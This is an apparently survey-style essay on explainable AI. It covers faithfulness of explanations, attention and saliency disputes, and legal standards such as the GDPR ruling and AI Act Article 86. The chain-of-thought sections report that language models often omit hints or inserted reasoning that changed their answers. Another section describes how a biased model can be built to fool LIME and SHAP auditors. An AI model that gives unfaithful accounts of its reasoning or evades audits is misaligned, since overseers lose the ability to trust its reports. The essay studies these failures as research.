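*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) argues that researchers have mostly tried to increase comprehension and have neglected misunderstanding, especially when people infer things an explanation doesn't contain. An applicant whose rejection letter says "with one missed payment, we would have approved your loan" may answer every question about missed payments correctly and still wrongly conclude that debts made no difference. Ordinary prediction tests could miss this error, but a researcher could test for it by including questions that the letter doesn't settle and counting "I can't tell"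 as the correct answer.

Most explanations are also one-way. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper from 2026, reports an analysis by Hoffman of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021. Hoffman sorted their explanations into seven kinds, from basic features of the input to an exchange in which the person and the system adapt to each other. Developers used the interactive kind least, though it contributed most to people's understanding. Reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss also found that static explanations are still more common, though more researchers are now trying interactive ones.

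*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* draws a drastic conclusion from such findings, recommending that experts verify what AI systems produce instead of explaining black boxes to users after the fact. The experiments on people don't justify giving up on explanations. Nearly all of them tested fixed displays that participants met for the first time, and some of those displays worked. The experiments also suggest inexpensive improvements that use evidence a lender already has. The lender could give applicants two main factors instead of eight, ask loan officers for their own judgement before showing them the model's, and flag unusual applications, as the warning about bathrooms did.

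### Experts as readers

A defender of availability can accept all these results and still argue that experts can use the evidence on applicants' behalf. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, used the same formula that distracted their participants to find where the model would fail. They saw from its coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they designed the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

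The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed most of the planted problems, which seems to count against this reply. But when many experts can see the evidence, only one has to notice a problem. Four of 11 people spotted the false ages. If other experts were equally likely to do so and worked independently, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of five would spot them. Only one person in 11 noticed the duplicate categories, so even with ten experts the chance would be about 61%. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers' questions pointed participants towards the affected features, and colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things. They are still a reason to publish the evidence widely rather than show it to a single reviewer.

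Experts can also explain the evidence to other people. *Gamut*, an investigation of how professional data scientists interpret models, found that they tailor explanations to their audience and weigh simplicity against completeness. The lender's data scientist could turn a page of SHAP values into two sentences for the refused applicant. This helps only if the data scientist has read the values correctly. A data scientist who mistook a SHAP value for the predicted risk of default would give the applicant a clear, simple explanation that was wrong, and the applicant would have no way to notice.

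## Whether an explanation that people accept describes the model

Readers can judge whether an explanation is clear and convincing, but a false explanation can be both. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models that process text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They complain that many researchers conflate the two or don't say which one they are measuring.

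Some developers attach a text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations that people have written. The generator learns how people justify decisions, but nothing in its training makes its explanations match how the model reached its decision. For example, a lender could train a generator on old letters from its loan officers. If the officers usually gave low income as the reason for a refusal, the generator's letters would too, even if the lender's model relied on postcodes.

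Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. The judge would probably ignore an explanation that made no sense. A garbled list of codes likewise leaves a refused applicant uninformed, but a convincing letter that wrongly gives income as the reason may lead them to look for a better-paid job that won't change the decision.

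### Tests that leave out readers' opinions

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation are no evidence of its faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one.

They also argue that better decisions by users aren't evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make fewer mistakes, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. So the better decisions that people made with explanations in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals don't show that those explanations were faithful.

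Researchers have instead tested explanations against models. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, these tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

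None of these holds in general. The Clock and Pizza networks are a counterexample to the first, because both add numbers with perfect accuracy but use different methods. A counterexample to the third is a network that refuses only applicants who have both a second missed payment and high debts, because neither fact has an effect without the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to how researchers use such tests. An explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others. For example, a lender could report that its attributions are reliable only for applicants with up to three missed payments.

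### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps that mark the pixels relevant to an image classifier's prediction. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change. In a second test, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the false labels. A method that explains how images relate to their correct labels should produce different heatmaps for this network.

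Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed both tests. GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the input, failed. Its heatmap of a bird hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random.

The bird's outline was still visible in that heatmap, so a viewer who expected the classifier to rely on the bird would probably have found it convincing. Adebayo and colleagues compared such heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model or training data, and the two looked strikingly similar. The same viewer would probably also accept a drawing of the bird's edges as an explanation of the classifier's prediction.

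Later work made the test less decisive. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise does very well on it, because two random heatmaps never resemble each other. They also found that a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay similar when the later layers are randomised. For example, if the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights, so randomising them should leave the lake unmarked.

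Binder and colleagues then ran a different test, in which they blurred the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how the prediction changed. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of the earlier result. Results also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed modified randomisation tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

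Binder and colleagues still accept that a good method should be sensitive to the model's weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly treats passing the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. If randomising the weights never changes a heatmap, the heatmap can't describe what the network has learned, but a heatmap that does change may still be wrong.

### A biased model with innocent explanations

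Adebayo and colleagues looked for accidental failures, while Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) asked in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* whether a company could deliberately hide a model's bias from an inspector.

Their method exploits a weakness of LIME and SHAP, which is that many of the altered inputs they submit to a model look nothing like real data. LIME, for example, might submit a loan application with 2.4 missed payments. Slack and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise such artificial inputs, then combined it with two models:

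1. If the input looks real, a biased model decides. It uses only a sensitive feature, such as race.
2. If the input looks artificial, an innocent model decides, using a feature unrelated to race or gender.

Real people therefore get the biased model's decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly receive the innocent model's. The researchers tested the attack on criminal records from the COMPAS data, crime figures for American communities, and German credit records. The table shows how often the attack moved the top attribution away from the sensitive feature when the innocent model used a single feature. The last column shows how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased model on real data.

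| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decisions as the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME made all the same decisions as the biased model. SHAP was harder to fool. On the communities data, the attack hid the bias in every case but changed a quarter of the decisions, so the company would have had to give up some of the discrimination it wanted to hide. With two innocuous features instead of one, the attack on SHAP succeeded in only 67% of cases in the COMPAS data and 71% in the communities data.

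Running both LIME and SHAP would help an inspector, because a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack. The inspector could also set explanations aside and tabulate the model's real decisions by race. The table would expose a model that decides by race alone, even if its attributions hide this. A subtler bias would be harder to find this way, because other differences between the groups could account for a gap in outcomes.

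The false attributions describe fairly accurately how the combined model responds to artificial inputs, but the applicant wants to know how it responded to a real input.

### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights faithfully explain the predictions of networks that read a text in both directions before weighting its words. Such networks were common at the time.

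Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when they deleted the word. For film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation between the weights and the gradient averaged about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that encodes each word separately. They suspect the correlation is lower in the first network because it reads the whole text first, so its encoding of each word also contains information about the surrounding words.

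Jain and Wallace also looked for different weights that would produce nearly the same prediction. For one negative review, the network gave most weight to "waste", as in "what a waste of time". They found alternative weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the network's output was still 0.01, which is strongly negative. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the output, so highlighting "waste" as the explanation is misleading.

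Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce the changed weights. They also pointed out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

They then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using weights as different as possible from the originals. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found. To see whether the new weights were as good as the originals, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave both sets to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The table shows its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

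| Weights given to the simpler model | Film reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the imitating network | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights clearly contain useful information, but this mainly shows that they pick out words that help with the task, which is evidence about reviews and patients. The weights could pick out such words without faithfully describing why the network made a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also acknowledge that their imitating networks should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation. They conclude that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants plausibility, faithfulness or both.

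Later research narrowed the dispute but didn't settle it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that researchers can't tell whether a network's different weights are another good explanation or a deceptive one unless they know which explanations are plausible for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that imitating networks trained for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another did not end up with different weights. The finding that very different weights can support the same predictions may therefore apply mainly to classification.

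### True highlights that mislead

Researchers can avoid the problem with attention by building a model in two parts. A selector picks some words from the text, and a predictor receives only those words. Most researchers accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input.

In a second paper from 2020, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg show how such highlights can still mislead. The selector could classify a review as positive and signal this by highlighting words near the beginning, or by highlighting more commas. The predictor could then use this pattern instead of what the words mean. A person who sees the highlights will assume that the meaning of the words affected the prediction.

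To test whether this is possible, they trained another network to guess a model's decisions from the positions of the highlights, without the words. The network guessed correctly 69% of the time for one model of IMDb reviews, compared with 50% by chance. The positions therefore contained information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the predictor used it. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the evidence is correct, but the reader's interpretation of it may be false.

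### Models that explain themselves in words

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call chain of thought. The reasoning is available to anyone who can see the output, and most people can read it. The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) lists chain of thought among methods that make a model understandable by design.

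Some researchers say that a reliable explanation should be factually accurate and logically correct. An explanation can have both properties without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 had both, but it didn't match the process that researchers traced inside the model.

Few researchers can trace a model's calculations in that detail, so they often use a simpler method, the hint test:

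1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the option in the hint.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

A model that switches to the hinted option on 80 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in 24 of those cases scores 30%. Some of the switches may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If 8 of the 80 would have happened anyway, the hint caused only 72, and the score rises to 33%. The marker also has to decide what counts as a mention, because reasoning that repeats the professor's remark without using it is less open than reasoning that gives the remark as a reason for the answer.

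The test's advantage is that the researchers know one real cause of the answer, because they supplied it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used hints that pointed to wrong answers. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news report on the work, says that the hints swayed the models, which often left them out of their reasoning. Mehta (2025) ran more than 9,000 test cases for *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* and calls the problem "systematic underreporting".

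Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The hint test supports the claim that it isn't sufficient, since someone who reads all of the reasoning may still not learn what changed the answer. Written reasoning also isn't necessary if researchers can learn how a model works by other means, as Nanda and colleagues did with a network that writes no reasoning.

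### Unfaithful or incomplete

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint test does not distinguish incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A language model's calculation is spread over many parts of the network, and a short text must omit most of it. They tested models on questions that take several steps to answer. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Explanations also mentioned hints much more often when the researchers let the models use more computation to produce their reasoning.

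Their reply shows that reasoning can fail the hint test and still be partly true. A model might follow a hint to option C and then work through real steps that support C, and those steps may have contributed to the answer.

But the missing hint matters, because the model would have given a different answer without it. A lender's letter that lists several true but minor factors and omits the postcode, the main reason for the decision, would mislead the applicant in the same way. More computation also helps only if the developer pays for it and the person sees the result.

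The final answer can show even less about what influenced the model than the reasoning before it does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports this difference in openly available models. A person who sees only the answer may therefore miss an influence that a developer could find in the reasoning.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' written reasoning. The insertions reliably changed the models' answers, so the written reasoning does influence them. But the models rarely disclosed the inserted sentences. When the insertions were extreme, disclosure was close to zero for most models, and Qwen3-235B disclosed them only 17.9% of the time. Disclosure was higher for more plausible insertions, but still limited.

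These findings partly support Zaman and Srivastava, because reasoning that affects a model's answer is evidence about the model. But the model can leave that reasoning out when it later explains its answer, so asking it why it gave the answer is a poor substitute for reading the reasoning. Someone who reads the reasoning can still miss a hint.

### Measuring faithfulness when the true process is unknown

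The hint test covers only the cause that the researchers planted. A model's explanations may mention every hint and still leave out other influences that nobody tested. To score a whole explanation, researchers would need to compare it with the model's true process, but they would have little need for the explanation if they already knew that process.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tests measures of faithfulness on cases where the correct ranking is known. The most faithful explanation of a model is the model itself, so it should get a perfect score, and explanations with more randomness added should score worse. Of the measures compared, only SURF, which the paper introduces, passed. The test can expose a bad measure, but a measure that passes may still misjudge which of two partly correct explanations is more faithful.

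When a model's process isn't known, most researchers remove the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. For images, they must first decide how to remove a part. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined this choice with a model that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches of each scan in the order that a heatmap ranked them and scored how quickly the model's confidence fell. A lower score means a faster fall, which suggests a more faithful heatmap. In one version, they replaced the patches with an extreme black that never occurs in real scans. In another, they blocked the patches inside the network so that they played no part in the calculation.

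| Order of removal | Black patches | Blocked patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the heatmaps did hardly better than a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. The unnatural patches probably disrupted the model wherever they appeared. With blocked patches, the same heatmaps did clearly better than a random order. A researcher who used only black patches could have concluded that none of the methods was faithful.

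Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods also changed with the type of removal. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two best methods swapped places but the differences between them were within the margin of error. Their scans also show why doctors' approval isn't enough to establish that a heatmap is faithful to the model. For a malignant case, all the heatmaps that explained a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion, as a radiologist would expect, but the methods that produced them differed considerably in faithfulness across the test scans.

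Jacovi and Goldberg's degrees of faithfulness are therefore harder to apply than they seem, because the degree depends partly on the test. A lender that claims its attributions are "90% faithful" should have to say how it removed the features, which applicants it tested and what a random ranking would have scored. A single claim, such as the one about a postcode in the next district, is easier to check because one run of the network shows whether it is true.

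Asking readers whether they understand a decision would not show whether the explanation describes the model, because readers of a letter that explains the decision falsely may be just as sure that they understand it as readers of a true one. A definition that requires only that users can understand an explanation therefore doesn't ensure that the explanation is faithful to the model.

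## Whether one definition can serve science, standards and law

Researchers can work with several definitions of explainability, but a standards body or a court has to tell companies what it expects of them. The official texts combine availability, understandability and faithfulness in different ways, so an explanation that satisfies one text can fail to satisfy another.

### NIST and ISO/IEC

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the part of its AI Risk Management Framework that lists what makes an AI system trustworthy, distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability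 as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes".

For the refused loan, explainability would cover an account of how the network turns an application into a score. The statement "With one missed payment, we would have approved your loan" would come under interpretability, because it gives the reason for the refusal without describing the network's mechanism. Many of the practitioners whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed would have used the two terms the other way round.

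NIST puts availability under transparency, which is the extent to which people interacting with a system can get information about it, whether or not they know they are interacting with one. Its definition of explainability doesn't mention a reader, so an engineer's diagram of the network could meet it. However, NIST also advises developers to adapt their descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill.

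NIST has changed its definition of explainability more than once. Under its four principles of 2021, a system could count as explainable if it met only the first, which is to supply evidence or reasons, although the principles also asked for explanations that people understand and that correctly reflect the system. In a draft taxonomy of AI risks from October 2021, NIST (2021) instead tied explainability to whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and classed it with other matters of perception. The 2023 framework defined it as a description of mechanisms. NIST has been more consistent in distinguishing explainability from interpretability. In a report from April 2021, NIST (2021) had already drawn on experimental psychology to argue that they are distinct requirements. NIST is now revising the framework, so the definition may change again.

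*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), provides a vocabulary for other standards and for communication among companies, government agencies and other parties. It defines explainability as a system's property of expressing the important factors that influence its results in a way that humans can understand. This covers all three conditions, because the system has to express something, people have to be able to understand it, and the factors must have influenced the result. The definition doesn't require anyone to learn about mechanisms, so a sentence naming the missed payments and the debts could be enough. But "humans" could mean statisticians or applicants, and the definition doesn't specify which factors are important.

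A newer technical specification, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (September 2025), covers the audience in more detail. It sets out separate objectives for ten kinds of party, including developers, auditors, authorities and "AI subjects", such as the refused applicant. It also treats the audience's expertise and the explanation's completeness and depth as properties that vary with what people need from an explanation. A draft from March 2025 included sections on confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessively persuasive explanations, so the standards bodies recognise that an explanation can convince people too easily.

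### A phone contract for €10 a month

The dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found CK not creditworthy enough.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions like this one. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide that information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In 2019, a federal court found that this was not enough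 for CK to understand how the company had arrived at the score. That decision became final, but the company provided nothing further. The City Council of Vienna refused to enforce the decision, saying the company had already done enough.

CK challenged the refusal before Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that the company had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
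- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had led to her being refused a €10 contract. The Vienna court suspected that the company's account was false. It pointed out that if people could not verify such accounts, any company could supply incorrect ones. It asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

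### Neither the formula nor every step

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", which has different senses in the official language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise that the information should be useful, the Romanian version relevant, and the Spanish and Polish versions important. The English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so a company can't pick the least demanding one.

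The GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision and to express their point of view, and the Court reasoned that these rights would not fully protect people who did not understand the reasons for the decision. Lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. The Court held that the binding article on access to information gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

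A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that complicated calculations don't excuse a company from its duty. It suggested that telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be transparent and intelligible enough, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

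The ruling combines all three conditions: the company has to provide the information, the person has to be able to understand it, and it has to describe what the company actually did. The last condition matters in CK's case because the company's account did not match its decision. If the real assessment differed from the equally weighted one the company described to her, the company has to explain how it reached the real one.

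The false letter that gives income as the reason for a refusal would therefore breach the GDPR, however clear it was. The lender with the two-input model could write:

"The only information we used about you was the number of payments you have missed and your debt-to-income ratio. We would have approved your loan if you had missed one payment instead of two, or if your ratio had been 0.26 instead of 0.6."

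This letter would probably be enough, because it tells the applicant which personal data the lender used, as the Court requires, and how different data would have changed the result. It gives only functional understanding. A company that may answer with a counterfactual doesn't have to describe the internal parts of its model, even though the judgment refers to the "mechanism" of automated decision-making.

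The ruling requires that the person *can* understand, which resembles "enables" in Chazette and colleagues' definition, so a company doesn't have to prove that anyone did. But the ruling doesn't settle whether the company must write for CK in particular or for a typical customer, and it provides no test of whether either could understand.

It also gives people less power to check an explanation than the Vienna court's expert had wanted. The Court didn't adopt the expert's list or entitle CK to other people's scores. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. CK should therefore get a short account she can follow, and a judge can examine evidence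 she may never see. This resembles the argument that experts can use evidence on behalf of people who can't, but the person affected must also receive a readable explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes on its own. Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) adds a right that also covers decisions a person makes using a system's output. If a decision involving certain high-risk systems significantly harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, the person harmed can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of how the system contributed to the decision and of the decision's main points.

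The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. If the lender's software refuses a loan automatically, the applicant can rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when a loan officer looks at the score and then decides. The applicant could then ask how much the score counted in the decision, which an explanation of the model alone would not show.

When the right starts is less clear. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties and creates a right for the person affected, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But a lender could argue that its system doesn't count as high-risk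 until the rules on high-risk systems apply. Until a court settles the point, an applicant with a claim under the GDPR is safer relying on that claim.

The table compares the conditions in these texts. "Implied" means that the wording makes little sense unless the explanation is true of the model.

| | Evidence available | Person can understand it | True of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (2023): transparency | Required | Advised | Not stated |
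| NIST (2023): explainability | Not stated | Advised | Implied |
| ISO/IEC (2022): explainability | Required | Required | Implied |
| GDPR, according to the Court of Justice | Required | Required | Required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Required | Required | Not stated |

A court would probably interpret Article 86 as requiring explanations to be true, because the Act uses the same word, "meaningful", as the GDPR. But the legislators did not write that requirement down, so lenders have to wait for a ruling.

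### The case for several definitions

Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, argue that a single definition of explainability is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage of the field. They draw on a theory from the sociology of technology that says different social groups give the same technology different meanings until one becomes generally accepted. Developers, regulators and users still give explainability different meanings. Ehsan and Riedl warn that forcing agreement too early could stifle innovation and lead to premature conclusions. They think researchers can make progress by using the different meanings instead of waiting for agreement.

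In the loan example, an applicant wants to know what to change, an auditor wants to know whether postcodes drive thousands of refusals, and an engineer wants to find the part of the network that responds to postcodes. If explainability meant only that applicants can understand a decision, the engineer's discovery would not count. A definition limited to describing mechanisms, as in NIST's framework, would leave out the counterfactual that tells the applicant what to change.

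Settling on a definition early could also lock in a bad method. If a regulator had decided in 2018 that an explanation is a list of SHAP values, lenders would still have had to send out those lists after Bilodeau and colleagues showed in 2022 how little an applicant can learn from them about what to change.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues more radically in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people can often achieve the aims behind interpretability without it, which makes the choice of definition less important. For example, an inspector who suspects a lender of discrimination can tabulate its decisions by race, and a lender checking accuracy can compare its predictions with later defaults. Neither check requires an explanation of any single prediction.

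Some doctors have reached a similar view. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, describe a panel of 37 experts convened by ESMO, the European Society for Medical Oncology, to set requirements for AI-based biomarkers. The panel classed performance and generalisability as essential but explainability only as recommended. On this view, a tool that gives reproducible results and has succeeded in clinical trials can be worth using even if nobody can explain each prediction. Innani and colleagues don't consider explainability strictly necessary in every case, but they think it contributes strongly to trust, especially when a tool is new, the stakes are high or a regulator is reviewing it.

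Krishnan's argument works well for questions about a model's overall record, but less well for someone who wants to contest a particular decision. If a lender records an on-time payment as missed, telling the applicant that the model is right about 95% of applicants doesn't help them challenge the result. They need to know that missed payments affected the decision. The Court of Justice relied on this need when it held that people must understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

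### The case for a common definition

An auditor can't compare lenders that measure different things. Suppose three lenders each claim a high score for explainability:

- The first sent attributions to 100% of the applicants it refused.
- The second found that 70% of readers could predict its model's decisions after seeing an explanation.
- The third explains its network with a simple rule that makes the same prediction for 95% of applicants.

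The first figure measures availability, the second simulatability and the third fidelity. The first lender has the highest number, but its applicants may understand nothing, and its attributions may be wrong. Research papers have the same problem. If one study asks people whether they understand an explanation and another asks them to predict the model's output, nobody can combine the results to find out which method works better.

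Innani and colleagues argue that loose terms make it harder to decide how much evidence of explainability a regulator should require before approving a medical tool, and that inconsistent usage among researchers, regulators and clinicians causes delays. They point to a similar problem with "validation", which means different things to machine learning researchers, laboratories and regulators. A group of specialists from several disciplines found that this confusion had documented consequences for bringing tools into clinical use.

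Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) tried to settle the vocabulary in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, arguing that regulators, social scientists and developers need shared terms. They invited 18 experts to a public meeting in April 2021, drew on eight disciplines, including law, philosophy and sociology, and examined earlier definitions and the Latin roots of the words. They define interpreting a system as making the overall process that generates its outputs understandable to a human, and explaining it as showing precisely which features or concepts it used for particular predictions.

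Four months after Graziani and colleagues published this proposal, NIST published nearly the opposite, using explainability for the mechanism and interpretability for the output. Researchers in 2026 still report that usage is divided, so proposing a careful definition evidently isn't enough to make it common.

But solving the auditor's problem doesn't require everyone to use "explainability" in the same way. The three lenders' figures would stop being misleading if each lender named the condition it had measured, and a regulator could then require all of them to use the same test for that condition. Ehsan and Riedl's argument doesn't count against this, because researchers could still study other conditions and invent other methods. A common test can become a bad one, though, so the regulator would need a way to replace it when better evidence appears.

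### Three proposals from 2026

*Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* breaks published definitions into small units of meaning and sorts the recurring ones under four headings: the AI system, the human user, their interaction, and the context. It then describes how definitions differ, for instance in how formal, measurable and specific they are, and in how much they depend on the user or the field.

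NIST's definition of explainability refers to only one of the four headings, the system. Chazette and colleagues' definition refers to all four, because in it an explainer gives an addressee information about a system in a context. A standards committee could use the headings as a checklist to find what its draft leaves out. But it can't use them to decide what to include, because a count of how researchers use a word doesn't establish how a law should use it.

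Zhong's GFGE framework describes how people produce explanations. An analyst makes sense of evidence and then gives an account of it to someone else, who must make sense of that account. Zhong defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account *intended* to make an outcome understandable. A lender could still meet this definition if its letters confused everyone who read them. Zhong treats whether the recipient can understand the account as a separate property, the interpretability of the explanation.

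The framework is useful to an auditor because it requires a record for every claim. The record states the claim's source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it depends on, what it covers, and its assumptions and limitations. For the claim "With one missed payment, we would have approved your loan", the lender would record that it ran the model on the altered application and got a probability of 43%. If the applicant had asked how to qualify, the lender would also need evidence that people can change the number of payments they have missed. Applicants can't undo a missed payment, so the framework would show that the letter doesn't answer the question.

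The framework would also stop a text generator from adding "your income is too low" on its own. Someone would first have to record this as a new claim and find evidence for it in the data, the model or its outputs.

A complete record can still contain a mistake, and Zhong acknowledges that fitting a method into the framework doesn't show that its explanations are faithful or that people understand them. He tested the framework's rules on only three methods, which he chose and coded himself, without a user study. Two auditors might fill in the same record differently, and he proposes checking this by having independent coders apply the rules to unfamiliar methods.

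Innani and colleagues restrict their definitions to computational pathology, in which AI systems analyse images of tissue. They define seven terms, each with a question that a reviewer can ask. A model is explainable if "faithful, context-appropriate evidence" accompanies its output, such as a heatmap beside a cancer grade. The evidence must therefore be both available and faithful. They use a separate term, *causability*, for whether the explanation helps a pathologist form a useful causal understanding, and another, *contestability*, for whether pathologists and patients can inspect, challenge, override or appeal a result.

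The division is useful because a reviewer can record separate findings instead of a single score for explainability. For example, if a model bases its cancer grades on marks at the edge of the slide and a heatmap correctly highlights those marks, the reviewer can record that the heatmap is faithful and that the marks have no clinical meaning.

The proposed tests are less clear than the terms. Innani and colleagues evaluate causability by whether experts agree with the explanation and whether it matches established clinical criteria. Both tests measure plausibility, so a false heatmap that highlighted the tumour would do well, while the heatmap of the slide's edge would do badly even though it shows the pathologist what is wrong with the model. They also include clinical plausibility among the tests of explainability itself, which brings back some of the confusion that the seven terms were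 meant to remove. A better test of causability would be whether pathologists can predict what the model will do with a new slide, or identify the cases in which they should overrule it.

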